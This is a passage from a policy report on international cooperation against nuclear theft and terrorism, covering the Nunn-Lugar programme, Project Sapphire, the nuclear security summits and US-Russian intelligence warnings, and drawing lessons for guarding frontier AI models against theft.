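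Within weeks, Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican, had added an amendment to a bill about a treaty on conventional forces in Europe. It let the president use up to $400 million from the existing defence budget to help the Soviet Union or its successor states destroy, transport and guard their weapons. The Senate agreed by 86 votes to 8, according to the Congressional Research Service review *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance* (Woolf, 2012). President George H. W. Bush signed the bill on 12 December 1991, two weeks before the Soviet Union ceased to exist. Three days after the signing, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney said on television that even if the Soviets kept control of 99 percent of their weapons, they could lose as many as 250.

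Some members of Congress called the money foreign aid and wanted to spend it on American forces. Senator Malcolm Wallop made the more serious objection that if Americans paid to protect and dismantle old Soviet weapons, Moscow could spend its own money on new ones. Senator Joe Biden replied that the United States would be "assisting ourselves".

Wallop's objection was right only to the extent that Moscow would have spent its own money without the help. If the Pentagon paid $10 million to guard a depot on which Russia would otherwise have spent $3 million, Russia would have $3 million more for missiles, not $10 million. In July 1993 Russia's atomic energy minister told President Boris Yeltsin that the two main weapons-design centres had not paid that month's salaries, according to a letter that Blanton and Savranskaya published. A government that short of money would probably not have bought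 new fences, so American money freed very little. The objection became stronger as Russia recovered.

Congress also attached six conditions. Before any money went out, the president had to certify that the recipient was "committed to" paying a substantial share, avoiding excessive military modernisation, keeping material from destroyed weapons out of new ones, letting Americans verify the destruction, obeying arms control treaties and respecting human rights. This wording left presidents a lot of discretion. President Clinton certified Russia for several years despite doubts about its chemical and biological weapons, because Yeltsin had promised to resolve those doubts. President George W. Bush had the same information but refused to certify Russia. The Pentagon then could not sign new contracts until Congress let Bush waive the conditions.

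### How the help reached Russia

Before the Pentagon could spend anything in a former Soviet state, the United States had to negotiate an umbrella agreement with that state's government, setting the legal terms for all projects there. Many in Congress had instead imagined Americans flying in, locking up the weapons and quickly taking them apart. The agreement with Russia, signed in June 1992, gave American staff legal immunities, let equipment through customs and made Russia liable for any accidents. It ran for seven years, and the Pentagon could award no new contracts if it lapsed.

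Each project started with a request from the recipient. The Pentagon then bought the equipment or hired a contractor, and Congress had told it to use American technology and technicians where it could. Most of the help therefore came as goods and services, which were harder to divert than cash. American officials also had the right to check that the recipient was using the equipment as agreed. For example, when the Pentagon helped Russia replace old railway cars, it confirmed that Russia had scrapped 38 of the old ones. From 1993 the Pentagon called this work cooperative threat reduction.

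The two sides found it easiest to agree about transport. The Pentagon supplied armoured blankets to protect warheads from attack on the way to storage, containers to hold them and safer railway cars, and eventually supported moving 1,000 to 1,500 warheads a year. The two governments still argued about how much the Americans could see, and shipments stopped from November 2004 until May 2005 while they settled the dispute.

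Securing storage depots was much harder. Russia was slow to tell the Americans how many sites needed better security and did not let them in to design it. The Pentagon bought 123 kilometres of fencing, but the Russian defence ministry insisted on installing it and, Woolf reports, made little progress. Alarms and other equipment sat unused because no American could enter the buildings. Russia did not grant even partial access until February 2003, more than ten years after the umbrella agreement. Four months earlier, Chechen gunmen had taken more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre, so the Russian military may by then have had its own reasons to worry about terrorists.

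Russia was least open about its biological weapons complex, although germs are easy to carry. It gave no complete list of the sites or people involved, and the Americans had particular trouble getting into four military facilities. The Pentagon could not reach agreements with the relevant ministries, so it worked through science centres that the State Department ran in Moscow and Kyiv. Those centres gave weapons scientists research grants so that they would not sell their knowledge abroad, and eventually supported about 58,000 people. The United States could fund scientists this way without getting access to their laboratories.

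Pentagon auditors found that the United States had spent nearly $100 million on a plant to dispose of fuel from old Soviet missiles, only for Russia to disclose in 2002 that it had already used the fuel to launch rockets into space. Representative Duncan Hunter took this as proof of waste. It also shows why checking matters, because nobody had made sure the fuel would still be there when the plant opened.

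### Counting the uranium

Making the enriched uranium or plutonium is the hardest part of building a bomb, and a thief who steals the material can skip it. In the Soviet Union, the secret police watched everyone, and the people who worked with the material lived in isolated cities. The American embassy in Moscow reported in 1994 that individual sites lacked the protection usual at American ones. When the police state weakened, there was often little else to stop a thief.

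The US Energy Department, which runs the American nuclear laboratories, called its work on this problem material protection, control and accounting. Protection means fences, hardened doors and guards. Control means rules on who may handle the material, and accounting means measuring it often enough to notice when some is missing. In 1992 an engineer at the Luch plant in Podolsk, near Moscow, stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in small amounts, keeping each theft within the losses that the plant's bookkeepers expected. Guards at the gate couldn't stop him because he worked there, but better accounting might have.

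The department started with quick fixes, such as stronger doors, new locks and barriers at entrances. It then fitted each site with alarms, monitoring systems and electronic access controls, and moved material from many buildings into fewer. Its budget for the work grew from less than $3 million in 1993 to $169 million in 2001.

Official negotiations moved slowly because Russia's atomic energy ministry was at first less open than its defence ministry. Scientists at the American laboratories therefore made their own contacts with their Russian counterparts. Siegfried Hecker, then director of Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first American atomic bombs, visited the Russian laboratories in February 1992. He later collected both sides' recollections in *Doomed to Cooperate* (2016). The scientists had spent their careers on the same problems and could recognise a poorly secured vault.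 Their informal projects became part of the Energy Department's programme, which began work at nuclear material sites in 1994.

In 1998 Hecker went to Semipalatinsk, a former Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan, where scavengers were digging for metal near tunnels that still contained plutonium. Russia knew which tunnels held the plutonium, and had to share that secret so that American and Kazakh teams could seal them. Russia probably found this easier to agree to than a tour of a working weapons depot, because the site was no longer Russian.

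### Project Sapphire

In the autumn of 1993 American officials learned that about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium was stored in a poorly protected plant at Ust-Kamenogorsk in Kazakhstan, according to Tirpak's *Project Sapphire*, an article in an American air force magazine. The uranium was left over from a Soviet programme to build submarine reactors. About 90 percent of it was uranium-235, the kind used in bombs. That is some 540 kilograms, enough for about 21 bombs by the International Atomic Energy Agency's measure of 25 kilograms per bomb. The National Interest's *Celebrating the Success of Project Sapphire* also says more than twenty. Frontline's *Project Sapphire* estimates 25 bombs of the Hiroshima type, which is too many, since that bomb used about 64 kilograms of uranium.

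Kazakhstan's president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, had already promised to give up nuclear weapons. His country had no facilities for looking after them and needed Western companies to develop its oil. Russian leaders showed no interest in the uranium and described it as waste. The three governments kept the plan secret so that nobody else would learn of the uranium and try to steal it first.

President Clinton approved the airlift on 7 October 1994. A team of 31 Americans worked 12-hour days in the plant from 14 October to 11 November, moving the uranium from 1,032 containers into 448 suitable for air transport. *Project Sapphire* (Kassenova, 2022) describes the trucks leaving at three in the morning on a freezing November night. Three large military cargo planes then flew the uranium to the United States in about 20 hours, and it ended up at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Clinton's cabinet announced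 the operation on 23 November. Kazakhstan received about $30 million in medical equipment, computers, vehicles and other goods.

The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, credits the operation with giving the whole programme a major boost. It worked because every party wanted the uranium gone. Kazakhstan gained money and goodwill, Russia lost nothing it valued, and the United States could remove the material instead of guarding it abroad for decades. The plant still handles other countries' uranium, and Kazakhstan has offered to store Iran's stockpile there as part of a peace deal with the United States, according to RFE/RL's *Project Sapphire*.

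### What the money bought

The Pentagon's part of the programme received about $8.8 billion from 1992 to 2012. Including spending by the Energy and State departments, the total was more than $13 billion. The table gives the main results. The weapons figures come from Nunn and Lugar's foreword to Harahan's book and cover all the former Soviet states.

| What the programme did | Total | Source |
|---|---|---|
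| Strategic warheads deactivated | More than 7,600 | Harahan |
| Nuclear-capable missiles destroyed | More than 2,500 | Harahan |
| Missile launchers destroyed | 1,187 | Harahan |
| Submarines and bombers destroyed | 33 and 155 | Harahan |
| Chemical weapons neutralised | More than 4,129 tonnes | Harahan |
| Russian buildings holding nuclear material with better security | 193 of 215 by September 2007 | Woolf |
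| Naval sites with better security | 39 for warheads, 11 for fuel | Woolf |
| Rocket force sites with better security | 25, at 11 bases | Woolf |

The Soviet Union had about 11,000 strategic warheads deployed when it collapsed, so the programme helped take roughly 70 percent of that number out of service. This was a great achievement in disarmament, but it did less to prevent theft, because a warhead on a missile in a guarded silo is already very hard to steal. Removing the warhead and sending it by train makes it easier to steal, at least until it reaches a secure depot. The last three rows of the table are more relevant to theft.

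In the early years, the Pentagon spent more than half of its money for the programme on destroying missiles, launchers, submarines and bombers. Many of these had been aimed at the United States, and Russia had agreed by treaty to get rid of them. The first American motive was therefore partly to disarm a rival, and the rivalry with Moscow alone would have justified the spending. The link with terrorists became prominent in the mid-1990s, and after the attacks of September 2001 nearly everyone who followed the programme made it.

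Russia also gained in the rivalry, because it became the only nuclear power among the successor states when Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet warheads on their territory. American money helped persuade the three governments, although it may not have been decisive in Ukraine. A Russian weapons expert wrote in 1994 that the warheads there would become dangerous after about 12 years of service and that Ukraine would eventually have to pay Russia to take them.

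Congress was less willing to fund projects whose benefit to Americans was less obvious. The House of Representatives tried repeatedly to cut money for a plant at Shchuch'ye that would destroy Russian nerve gas, arguing that the gas was more of an environmental problem for Russia than a threat to the United States. Congress stopped the funding for two years, and the plant did not open until 2009.

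### Why the work with Russia ended

The two governments renewed the umbrella agreement in 1999 and again in 2006, days before it was due to expire. By then Russia wanted American contractors to be liable for damage they caused through sabotage, and the Americans accepted that contractors might be liable in some future projects. The agreement was next due to expire in June 2013.

In mid-2012 Washington sent Moscow a draft extension with most of the old terms. The Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2015) explains why Russian officials turned it down. Russia could now pay for much of the work itself, and the officials did not want American contractors inside sensitive military sites. They also thought it unfair that Americans could inspect Russian facilities when Russians had no similar access to American ones. Some American analysts thought Russia's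 request for more balance was reasonable, but Pentagon contracting rules still required access.

The agreement lapsed in June 2013, and the two countries continued under a narrower one that left out Russia's defence ministry. This ended American help with securing warheads and dismantling missiles, although much of that work was nearly finished. The Energy Department expected to keep improving security at sites with nuclear material. Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, and late that year it told the United States that it would no longer accept help in securing its weapons-grade uranium and plutonium. Congress later banned the Energy Department from spending its nonproliferation money in Russia unless the secretary of energy waived the ban.

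Russian officials suspected the Americans of spying from the start. In March 1992 Yevgeny Primakov, the head of Russian foreign intelligence, warned Yeltsin that the Americans wanted a complete inventory of Russia's nuclear weapons so they could bring the weapons under American control. In the same letter, published by Blanton and Savranskaya, he wrote that agreements useful to both sides were possible. Primakov's suspicion had some basis, since anyone who works out how to protect a depot also learns how to get into it. Russian nationalists have since described the programme as forced disarmament, according to the National Security Archive.

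The United States and Russia continued some joint work that did not require either to open its own sites. In September 2013, three months after the agreement lapsed, they agreed on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons, which the United States then helped destroy outside Syria. They also kept removing reactor fuel from third countries after Russia refused American help at its own sites.

### Was anyone going to steal a bomb?

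The 250 missing warheads that Cheney warned about never appeared. Blanton and Savranskaya give much of the credit to the Nunn-Lugar programme. But Cheney's figure was simply 1 percent of 25,000, and he had no evidence that 1 percent would escape. It is also hard to credit American fences, because the most chaotic years were the early 1990s and the Pentagon could not get inside Russian warhead depots until 2003. In the early years the programme's main contribution against theft was probably helping to bring scattered warheads back to Russia. Otherwise the credit belongs mostly to the Russian soldiers and technicians who kept guarding the weapons when their wages came late or not at all. Nunn and Lugar themselves wrote that it is impossible to determine which tragedies their programme prevented.

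The political scientist John Mueller doubts that there was much to prevent. In *Atomic Obsession* (2010) he lists twenty things a terrorist group would have to get right, including finding corrupt insiders who would not betray it, building a bomb that worked, and smuggling the bomb to its target. If the group had an even chance at each, it would succeed at all twenty about once in a million attempts. With a one in three chance at each, which Mueller thinks more realistic, the odds would be about one in 3.5 billion.

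Those odds are so long partly because the calculation treats the steps as independent. A group with the money, discipline and contacts to buy uranium is also more likely than others to find a good engineer. Suppose a group has a 50 percent chance at each of the first five steps and, if it clears them, a 90 percent chance at each of the other fifteen. Its overall chance is then about one in 155. Several groups may also try, which would raise the chance that one succeeds. Neither set of numbers comes from data, but the result changes several thousandfold depending on how closely the steps are assumed to be linked, which nobody can test.

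Matthew Bunn, a Harvard researcher who for years tracked how well Russia guarded its nuclear material, had reached a very different figure in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (2006). He multiplied the number of groups likely to try by their chances of getting material, turning it into a bomb and delivering it. One plausible set of inputs gave a 29 percent chance of a nuclear terrorist attack within ten years and an expected loss of $1.17 trillion. Bunn stressed that these estimates were very uncertain, but argued that even a far smaller risk would justify strong measures.

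His figures imply that one attack would cost about $4 trillion. The American programmes cost about $620 million a year, so they would pay for themselves if they lowered the yearly chance of an attack by about 0.015 percentage points. Bunn puts the yearly risk at 3.4 percent, so the programmes would need to remove less than a two-hundredth of it. On Mueller's numbers, the savings from preventing terrorism could not cover their cost, although the programmes also paid for the destruction of missiles and submarines.

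No terrorist has set off a nuclear bomb, which fits Mueller's view but does not rule out Bunn's. If the risk had stayed at 29 percent per decade, as in Bunn's example, the chance of no attack in the two decades since 2006 would have been 0.71 × 0.71, or about 50 percent. The absence of an attack is therefore about twice as likely if Mueller is right as if Bunn's example is, which is a reason to lower one's estimate of the risk, but not by much.

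The engineer at Podolsk was not the only thief. In December 1994, Czech police seized about 2.7 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in Prague. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the Tokyo sarin attack, had many followers in Russia and looked into buying a nuclear warhead there, without success. Stolen material did not reach a capable buyer in any of these cases. Better security makes such a sale less likely, which is the best argument for the programme, even for someone who thinks Bunn's 29 percent is much too high.

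### Fear or poverty

If fear of terrorists had overcome the rivalry, the joint work should have survived when relations got worse. If Russia accepted help only because it was poor, the work should have shrunk as Russia grew richer. Five moments help distinguish these explanations.

| Year | Relations | Russia's finances | Joint work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Russia's objections | The rouble had collapsed the year before | Both sides renewed the agreement |
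| 2006 | Cooling | Growing oil income | Both renewed it, with changes on liability |
| 2008 | Russia went to war with Georgia | Much stronger than in the 1990s | The main improvements at warhead depots were finished by the end of the year |
| 2013 | Strained | Able to pay for much of the work | The defence ministry withdrew |
| 2014 | Russia annexed Crimea | Able to pay, though the rouble was falling fast | Russia refused most of the remaining help |

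The joint work to secure Russia's nuclear weapons survived serious quarrels between the two countries in 1999 and 2008, and Russia Matters also describes steady support through changes of leadership in both. This is evidence that a shared threat sustained the cooperation, but Russia had other reasons to continue. In 1999 it badly needed the money, and Harahan reports that it asked for more help after the rouble collapsed. By 2008 the depots were nearly finished, and stopping would have meant giving up equipment that Russia wanted.

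The defence ministry's withdrawal is the strongest evidence that Russia had cooperated because it was poor. The ministry withdrew before Crimea, when relations were poor but not hostile, and the main changes had been in Russia's income and its willingness to put up with inspectors. The refusal in 2014 looks more like the result of hostility, because Russia turned down free help while its currency was falling.

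Fear of theft still led to some cooperation. After September 2001 Russian generals asked for help moving hundreds of warheads from operational bases to national depots, and in 2005 Presidents Bush and Putin agreed to speed up the work on storage sites. Russia was no longer desperate for money by then. In 2002 it had promised $2 billion for an international programme to secure and destroy weapons of mass destruction, but it went on accepting American help for another decade. Both governments seem to have been worried enough about theft to cooperate when one of them needed the money. After Russia stopped needing it, they were still worried enough to work together in other countries, but not to let each other into their own depots.

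China today is more like Russia in 2013 than Russia in 1992. It can pay for its own security, its officials are wary of American inspectors, and no collapse has left its laboratories unguarded. The United States could not gain access to Chinese AI labs by paying for their security, as it did at Russian nuclear sites, and an American lab seems equally unlikely to admit Chinese inspectors.

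## What the nuclear security summits achieved and left out

The American programme after 1991 dealt with Russia and its neighbours. Dozens of other countries also held uranium or plutonium that could be used in a bomb, much of it as fuel for research reactors that the United States or the Soviet Union had supplied during the Cold War. In April 2009 President Barack Obama called nuclear terrorism the most immediate and extreme threat to global security, and set a goal of securing all vulnerable nuclear material within four years. He invited world leaders to Washington the next year to work on that goal. They met again in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington in 2016.

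### Pledges in place of a treaty

Forty-seven countries sent delegations to the first summit, and presidents or prime ministers led 38 of them, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security Summit at a Glance*. A treaty among that many governments would have taken years, so the organisers asked each leader to bring a promise that the country could keep by itself, such as shutting a reactor or passing a law. Diplomats called these promises house gifts. The leaders also agreed a joint statement at each summit, but it stayed vague because everyone had to accept the wording.

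The next summit served as a deadline, because no leader wanted to arrive with nothing to report. In 2010 Ukraine promised to give up its highly enriched uranium. The last shipment left for Russia in March 2012, days before the Seoul summit. The White House (2016) said the uranium was enough for four bombs and called its removal particularly vital given Russia's later violations of Ukraine's territory.

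Groups of countries also made joint pledges, known as gift baskets. In the most demanding one, 35 countries promised at The Hague to meet the security guidelines of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body, and to let outside experts review their work. Russia and China did not sign at the time, but China joined in 2016. Joint pledges let willing countries go ahead without the others, but countries that stayed out faced no penalty.

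### What the countries gave up

Obama told the last summit that countries had made some 260 specific commitments and carried out three quarters of them, according to his speech in the US government's GovInfo archive (2016). The White House reported that countries had removed or diluted weapons-usable material at more than 50 facilities in 30 countries, enough for over 150 nuclear weapons. Japan alone gave up more than 500 kilograms. The summits' official website lists 24 research reactors and isotope plants that shut down or switched to less enriched fuel, in 15 countries including China, Russia and the United States.

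American officials count a country as free of highly enriched uranium once it has less than a kilogram, and in 2016 the White House expected Indonesia to become the 30th such country (*Fact Sheet on Joint Statement on High-Density Fuel Development*). The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that former Senator Sam Nunn co-founded, uses the same threshold in an index of how well countries protect weapons-usable material. Nunn said 52 countries had such material in 1992, according to Exchange Monitor. The Express Tribune reported that seven countries gave up theirs in the two years before NTI's 2014 index, but only one did in the two years before the 2016 index.

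| Year of count | Countries with weapons-usable material | Average number giving it up each year since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 52 | |
| 2012 | 32 | 1.0 |
| 2014 | 25 | 3.5 |
| 2016 | 24 | 0.5 |
| 2023 | 22 | 0.3 |

The jump between 2012 and 2014 suggests that the summit deadlines worked, although the United States had been paying to remove such material for years and some countries would probably have acted anyway. The pace then dropped, partly because the countries with the least use for their material had already given it up. Argentina, one of the two countries that left the list after the 2016 count, had diluted its last four kilograms, according to the White House's (2016) summary of national reports.

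The summits also helped to bring a treaty change into force. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, in force since 1987, mainly covered material moving between countries. In 2005 its members agreed an amendment that required them to protect material in use and storage at home, and to make sabotaging a nuclear plant a crime. It could take effect only once two thirds of them had ratified it, and leaders at successive summits urged governments to do so. The United States ratified in 2015, and Nicaragua supplied the last ratification needed in April 2016, a week after the final summit. The amendment took effect that May.

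### Military stocks and Russia's absence

The highly enriched uranium that countries gave up was enough for 150 bombs, or 3.75 tonnes at 25 kilograms per bomb. That was about 0.2 percent of the roughly 1,800 tonnes of weapons-usable material then in the world. The percentage understates the benefit, because a thief would probably find a university reactor easier to rob than an army depot. But the summits left most of the world's material alone. According to NTI's *2016 Nuclear Security Summit Progress Report*, 83 percent of it was military and outside international mechanisms. The leaders' closing statements in 2014 and 2016 mentioned this military material only to reaffirm that each state was responsible for securing its own. The amended convention also exempts it.

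The nuclear powers could not have made precise pledges about their military stocks without telling one another how they guarded them. Russia had kept American experts out of its warhead depots for a decade to avoid revealing this. Britain and the United States published general accounts of their security measures in 2016, but these contained nothing useful to a spy.

Nobody systematically verified the pledges, either. Removals were fairly easy to confirm, because American or IAEA staff often helped to pack the uranium and another country received it. But when a government promised to train its guards better or tighten its regulations, other countries had only its own report to rely on. Obama's figure of three quarters of pledges fulfilled combines confirmed removals of uranium with improvements that no outsider had inspected.

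The summits worked least well between the rivals themselves. *NSS At A Glance*, an official summary from before the last summit, reports that Russia diluted more than 5.8 tonnes of civilian uranium with American support, enough for over 230 weapons. That is more than the total from the 30 countries. But Russia annexed Crimea shortly before the March 2014 summit in The Hague. Russia sent its foreign minister to the summit, and the G7 leaders, meeting in the same city, suspended Russia from the G8.

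That autumn Russia said it would not take part in the 2016 summit. Its foreign ministry objected that the organisers had too much influence and wanted to write instructions for bodies such as the IAEA, where Russia was a full member. The objection had some basis, since the 2016 summit did adopt action plans for the IAEA, the United Nations and three other bodies. Still, the timing suggests that Crimea mattered more, since Russia was also turning away American help with nuclear security at home. More than 50 countries attended the summit in Washington, but Russia, which had the largest stock of weapons-usable nuclear material, did not.

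### Rules that outlasted the summits, and one body that did not

The summits added to an already large number of international arrangements on nuclear security. King's College London's *Nuclear Security Briefing Book* (2022) covers at least ten, two of which were designed specifically to address non-state actors.

The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 unanimously in April 2004, two months after the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan admitted selling nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. The resolution forbids states to help non-state actors get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also requires every state to make it a crime for non-state actors to make or acquire these weapons, and to secure the materials involved and control its borders and exports. It binds all UN members, including those that never signed a treaty on such weapons. Some developing countries complained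 that the Council's 15 members were making law for everyone else.

The duty to secure materials extends in principle to military stocks, which the summits barely touched. But the resolution requires only "appropriate effective" measures, and each government decides what those are. A Security Council committee, which has no inspectors, collects national reports and matches countries that need help with others that offer it. Almost every state has reported at least once, but at the 2016 summit only ten countries mentioned steps to carry out the resolution, according to the White House's summary of national reports.

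The resolution suited the rival powers because each could carry it out alone. The United States did not need to enter a Russian building or share a secret with a Russian official. That may be why the resolution survived the worst break between the two countries. In November 2022, nine months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Security Council extended the committee's mandate for ten years, and Russia did not use its veto. The resolution's survival supports the case for a similar one on AI, though a rule can last for decades partly because it requires little of anyone.

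The Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism depended much more on the United States and Russia. Presidents George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin announced it in St Petersburg in July 2006. According to NTI's *Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism (GICNT)*, 13 countries agreed on eight principles that October, including better accounting for nuclear material and no safe haven for nuclear terrorists. Other countries joined by writing to the United States and Russia, the co-chairs, and needed approval from both. By 2019 there were 89 members.

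Most of the initiative's work was training. In 2008 Kazakhstan and eight other countries rehearsed a response to terrorists seizing a nuclear facility outside Almaty, and in 2012 Russia hosted an exercise on detecting nuclear material. Officials could practise together without seeing each other's depots, and they continued after Russia annexed Crimea. On 20 March 2014, two days after the annexation, the United States and Russia joined five other members in a statement reaffirming the need to work together. In 2015 the members kept the United States and Russia as co-chairs. In March 2016 Russia signed a joint statement on the initiative for that year's summit, which it then boycotted.

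NTI's fact sheet *Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism (GICNT)* (2019) called the initiative a rare example of successful US-Russian collaboration in this century. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *President Putin Affirms Importance of GICNT* (2019) reported that Putin sent the initiative's members a message that June about the importance of continuing despite a difficult global situation.

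In 2022 the initiative announced that it was pausing all official meetings until further notice. The United States then set up a replacement with Romania, the Global Forum to Prevent Radiological and Nuclear Terrorism. NTI (2026) counts 63 members, not including Russia, China or India. The initiative had asked neither the United States nor Russia to reveal anything sensitive, but it still collapsed once relations between them became bad enough. China and India took no part in the invasion of Ukraine, but they also lost one of their main places to work on nuclear security with the West.

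### The centre in Beijing

China and the United States had tried to work together on nuclear security before the summits. From the mid-1990s, scientists from American weapons laboratories met their Chinese counterparts, and in 1998 they demonstrated in Beijing how to guard and count nuclear material. The next year a US congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs, and the exchanges stopped.

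At the 2010 summit, President Hu Jintao proposed a nuclear security centre in China, and the Chinese and US governments signed an agreement on it in January 2011. China paid for the building, and the US energy and defence departments supplied equipment. The US energy secretary attended the centre's opening in March 2016, two weeks before the final summit. Guards and engineers from China and other Asian countries can train there, test alarms and cameras, and practise measuring nuclear material.

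Because the centre held no weapons or working stockpile, it avoided the dispute that had held up American work in Russia. Chinese engineers could study American equipment and methods without showing any American how real Chinese sites were guarded, but this also meant that Washington could not check whether those sites improved. The two sides mostly gained shared methods and officials who knew one another. China did not need the money, so the centre is better evidence than Nunn-Lugar that a country can accept this kind of help because it finds the help useful.

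The United States and China went further with small research reactors that China had built at home and sold abroad, each of which ran on about a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium. They converted one near Beijing to safer fuel in 2016. They then worked with the IAEA to convert others in Ghana in 2017 and Nigeria in 2018, and the old uranium went back to China. By the time of the Nigerian conversion, the two countries were in a trade war. Removing uranium from a third country did not require either government to share secrets with the other, and a theft there would have embarrassed China as the supplier.

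### From the last summit to Shenzhen

After 2016 no leader took over the summits. About 40 countries formed a contact group of officials to keep the work going, but officials reporting to one another do not create deadlines that get a president's attention. NTI (2023) found that the work had stalled after the summits and that nuclear security was getting worse for the first time. The median score of the countries with weapons-usable material fell by 2.5 points, and NTI listed eight of them as having increased their stocks since 2020: France, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United Kingdom. All except Iran and North Korea had taken part in the summits.

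In the latest index, from September, NTI (2026) found that security conditions had deteriorated dramatically in Russia and the United States, which it estimates hold 79 percent of the world's weapons-usable nuclear material. Both countries had suspended international cooperation, and Russia was producing more material. The US score fell mainly because the country's nuclear regulator had become less independent. That drop was the largest for any country since the index began. NTI's president, Christine Wormuth, called it "a historic lapse in nuclear security leadership" in *Russia and United States Retreat from Nuclear Security* (2026).

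Twelve other countries are still improving, but 47 have yet to ratify the 2005 amendment, whose parties will hold a review conference in 2027. Insiders have played a part in nearly all documented thefts and acts of sabotage, yet only 26 of the 50 countries and areas with weapons-usable material or nuclear facilities require staff to report suspicious behaviour.

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen, the first three-way meeting of American, Chinese and Russian leaders. They issued a four-point declaration, published by the White House as *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) and by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). The first three points concern UN reform, petroleum supplies and limits on the International Criminal Court. In the fourth, the leaders reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised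 a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

The promise has no date and names no officials. It also leaves out terrorists and the security of nuclear material, the two subjects at the centre of Bush and Putin's 2006 initiative. A dialogue on proliferation could cover both, but "proliferation" usually means more states getting the bomb. Still, the agreement to talk at all is new, because China has long refused three-way nuclear talks on the grounds that its arsenal is much smaller than the other two countries' arsenals. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *China and Russia release 'peace declaration' after Trump, Xi, Putin meeting*, judged that Trump's three-day trip had produced few tangible victories.

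### Which countries the fear moved

Fear of nuclear terrorism brought dozens of leaders together for four summits, which few other subjects have done. Countries did the most where they had little to lose. Ukraine and Argentina gave up uranium they had little use for and gained American goodwill and public recognition in return. The states with the largest stocks kept them and did not share the details of how they secured them. Some added to their stocks after the summits.

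The nuclear summits are a discouraging comparison for a large summit on stolen AI models. Most of the countries attending would have no frontier model to guard, so they could help only in limited ways, such as arresting thieves or checking who rents computing power. The United States and China would be in the position that the United States and Russia held at the nuclear summits. Fifty governments could embarrass Washington and Beijing into making promises, but they could not tell whether the two had kept them.

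## How rival states have dealt with hackers and terrorists

After a model is stolen, governments have to find the thieves or learn what they are planning. The closest precedents are cases where one government learned of a terrorist plot in a rival's country or wanted a rival to arrest hackers.

### Warnings about terrorist plots

In December 2017 President Vladimir Putin telephoned President Trump to thank him for a CIA warning. The Kremlin said the information had been enough for Russian agencies to find and detain a group that planned to bomb the Kazan Cathedral in St Petersburg and other sites, according to MPR News' *Kremlin says Putin thanked Trump for CIA tip on bombings* (2017). Putin promised to share anything Russia learned about threats to the United States. The White House's *Readout of President Donald J. Trump's Call with President Vladimir Putin* (2017) gives much the same account.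 Two years later Russia detained two of its citizens over a plan to attack St Petersburg at New Year, and Putin called Trump again to thank him for the tip, The Washington Times (2019) reported.

A 2015 directive, quoted in FAS's *Intelligence Agencies Have a “Duty to Warn” Endangered Persons* (2015), requires American intelligence agencies to pass on credible and specific information about a coming killing or kidnapping to the intended victims or those who protect them, including foreigners. The agencies therefore don't have to decide each time whether Russia deserves a warning. They may stay silent if a warning would unduly endanger their sources or operations, but they can also name the target of a plot without revealing how they found out.

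The channel also predates the sanctions. In *Russia's Impact on US National Interests* (2021), George Beebe, a former head of Russia analysis at the CIA, traces it to 1983, when the CIA and the KGB, the Soviet security service, set up a secret line code-named Gavrilov. They did so although they were on opposite sides of a war in Afghanistan. In January 2018 the heads of Russia's domestic and foreign intelligence services, the FSB and the SVR, met CIA Director Mike Pompeo in Washington. Both were under Western sanctions over Ukraine, and the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, protested, according to RFE/RL's *CIA Director Defends Meeting With Russian Spy Chiefs*. Pompeo replied that ignoring chances to work with the Russian services against terrorism "would put American lives at greater risk", as quoted in The Daily Beast's *Pompeo*. He defended the contact as protection for Americans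 rather than a favour to Russia, which helps explain why sanctions did not end it.

The United States continued to warn Russia about terrorist attacks during the war in Ukraine. On 6 March 2024 it told the FSB that the Islamic State might attack Crocus City Hall, a concert venue on the edge of Moscow, The Washington Post reported. The next day the American embassy publicly advised its citizens to avoid large gatherings for 48 hours. On 19 March Putin called the Western warnings "outright blackmail". Three days later gunmen killed more than 140 people at Crocus City Hall.

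Russia took some action on the warning. The warning also mentioned a plan to attack a synagogue, according to one American official, and the day after receiving it the FSB announced that it had prevented such an attack. A cloakroom attendant at Crocus City Hall said that staff had received instructions and that security checks had become stricter. However, the warning had "the right venue but imprecise timing", according to The New York Times' *U.S. Intelligence Warning to Moscow Named Specific Target of Attack*, and some American officials thought the Russians relaxed when nothing happened in the first few days.

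The New York Times reported that American officials had also told Moscow only what they thought necessary, for fear of exposing their sources. The SVR's director later complained that the information was too general. Withholding sources makes it safer to warn a rival but gives the rival less reason to believe the warning.

Americans have made the same mistake. In 2011 the FSB told the FBI and the CIA that Tamerlan Tsarnaev, who lived in the United States, was associating with extremists. American investigators decided he was no threat, and in 2013 he and his brother bombed the Boston Marathon. Beebe writes that the two sides still dispute whether the Americans failed to follow up or the Russians told them too little.

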